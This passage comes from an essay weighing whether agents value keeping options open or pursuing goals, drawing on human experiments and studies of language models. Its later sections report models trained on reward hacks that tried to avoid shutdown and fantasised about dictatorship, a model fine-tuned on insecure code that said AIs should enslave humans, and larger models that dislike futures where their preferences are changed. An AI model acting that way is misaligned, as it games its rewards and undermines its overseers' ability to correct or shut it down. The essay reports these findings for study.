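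In another version of the game, scrambled pictures and nonsense names replaced the familiar elements. The possible combinations were the same, but players could no longer guess what an element might lead to. Empowerment had a coefficient of 0.30 among 97 people who played with meaningful names, and −0.05 among 98 who played the scrambled version. The players had to understand the world before they could seek control over it, the reverse of the order Wissner-Gross proposed.

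Brändle and colleagues tested for empowerment and found it, as the option-first view predicted. But the aim of the game is to make elements, so a player who only wants a large collection should also make "human" early, because it leads to 83 more. Telling players that they have one move left could separate the two motives. A collector would then be indifferent between "human" and "alien", since each adds one element, while someone who values options for their own sake would still make "human".

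*Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* cites work by Melnikoff and colleagues, who found that adults maximised empowerment and who linked empowerment to "flow", the feeling of effortless mastery. Yiu and colleagues found that both children and adults used empowerment as a clue to what causes what. For example, someone who can turn a lamp on and off at will has learned which switch controls it.

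### Options that people give up

Some people choose to lock away their own money, which they would not do if they valued having options above all else. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) offered 710 customers of a Philippine bank a savings account that blocked withdrawals until a date or an amount the customer had chosen. The account paid no extra interest, but 202 customers (28%) opened one. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among customers assigned to receive the offer than in the control group.

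A customer with an ordinary account could do everything the locked account allowed by leaving the money alone. Counting options therefore favours the ordinary account, as does the simplest form of utility theory, in which preferences never change and extra options can do no harm. The locked account makes sense for people who expect to be tempted. Such a person might prefer a small sum today to a larger one next month, but prefer the larger sum when both are at least six months away. Ashraf and colleagues asked customers about such choices before offering them the account. Women who showed this pattern were more likely to open the locked account, as the temptation theory had predicted.

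The lock helps only because the customer expects to make a bad choice, and we need a goal to judge a future choice as bad. A defender of the option-first view could say that the savings would buy more freedom later, but the customer could have saved the same money without the lock. Most customers refused the offer, so a taste for keeping money available may be just as common, though some of them may not have needed the help.

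Too many options can also put people off. In a study by Iyengar and Lepper, summarised by Perdue and colleagues, more shoppers approached a table with 24 jams than one with six, but they were less likely to buy any. This would be a problem for the option-first view if it were a general pattern. But Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, combined 50 experiments and found an average effect close to zero, with large differences between studies. Utility theory can also explain why shoppers bought less often at the larger table, because comparing more jams takes more effort, so the jam study is weaker evidence than the locked accounts.

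### Do language models have utility functions?

Researchers can ask a language model to compare as many possible futures as they like, which they can't do with a pigeon. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, by answering "A" or "B". They asked each question several times, with the outcomes in both orders, then fitted a utility function that allowed for some randomness in the answers.

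This test could have shown that no utility function fit the models' choices, which would be impossible if the function could depend on anything. If a model picked a preference between each pair of outcomes at random and kept to it, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle, in which it preferred X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

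Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models value some states as means to others. They described situations with two starting points and two possible endings. One starting point might lead to the good ending 70% of the time and the other 20%. If the good ending is worth 1 and the bad one 0, the starting points should be worth 0.7 and 0.2. Larger models' answers fitted this pattern better, and the fit disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities. If the goals-first explanation is right, starting points should get their value from the endings.

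The method has weaknesses. Consistency alone doesn't show that a model cares about outcomes, since a model that always chose the longer sentence would also rank options consistently. The models had to pick a side, so they could not express indifference. Averaging over both orders of the options also hides some inconsistency, because a model that always answered "A" would look indifferent. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that models' answers to questions about cultural values changed considerably with the format of the question. However, Mazeika and colleagues could predict the fitted utilities from the models' internal activity, and more accurately in larger models. This suggests that the models represent something like a ranking, but not that they act on it.

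Two of their results bear on the value of options. The researchers scored outcomes by how much power each would give an AI. Regardless of size, models moderately favoured outcomes that brought power without coercion, but larger models were strongly averse to coercive power. An agent that wanted as many options as possible would have no reason to object to coercion as such. The models' aversion probably reflects human writing and the companies' training, both of which are mostly against coercion.

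Mazeika and colleagues also asked models about futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes would be reversed. Larger models disliked these futures more when the preference at stake was stronger. Omohundro predicted this in 2008 for agents with goals, and it counts against the option-first view. However, the models were only answering questions, and Mazeika and colleagues note that this is not evidence of actively resisting change.

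### What training can explain

A language model first learns to predict text, most of it written by people, and developers then adjust it with human examples and rewards. Its coherent preferences could therefore be copied from preferences that people express in writing. GPT-4o's choices between $1,000 now and larger sums later support this reading because, like people's choices, they show steep discounting at first and much less later. Neither a standard reinforcement learning agent nor an occupancy agent discounts in this way, since both use a constant discount factor γ.

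Copying also limits the models' value as evidence about where goals come from. They show that a system can acquire fairly consistent preferences without a drive to keep its options open, since their developers did not train them to do that. But the people who wrote the training text may have had that drive, and the models could have copied the preferences it produced.

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) measures empowerment, or how much control agents have over what happens next, by estimating how much information their actions carry about later states in language games and on websites. Agents with more empowerment tended to do better at their tasks. As with mobility in chess, this doesn't show that they succeeded by pursuing control. An agent that knows how to use a website will have more influence over what appears next, whatever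 its goal.

If almost any goal gives an agent a reason to seek power, training on a narrow task might produce power-seeking in general. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models on over a thousand examples of cheating on small, harmless tasks, such as writing a poem to please a flawed grading rule. GPT-4.1, one of these models, then sometimes fantasised about ruling as a dictator and tried to avoid being shut down, which at first sight looks like instrumental convergence.

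An earlier experiment suggests another cause. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws, and it began to say in unrelated conversations that AIs should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for the same kind of code for a computer security class. Both versions taught the model the same narrow skill, so if having a task produced a drive for power, that drive should have appeared in both. The difference suggests that the model had learned what sort of character writes such code and answered other questions as that character would.
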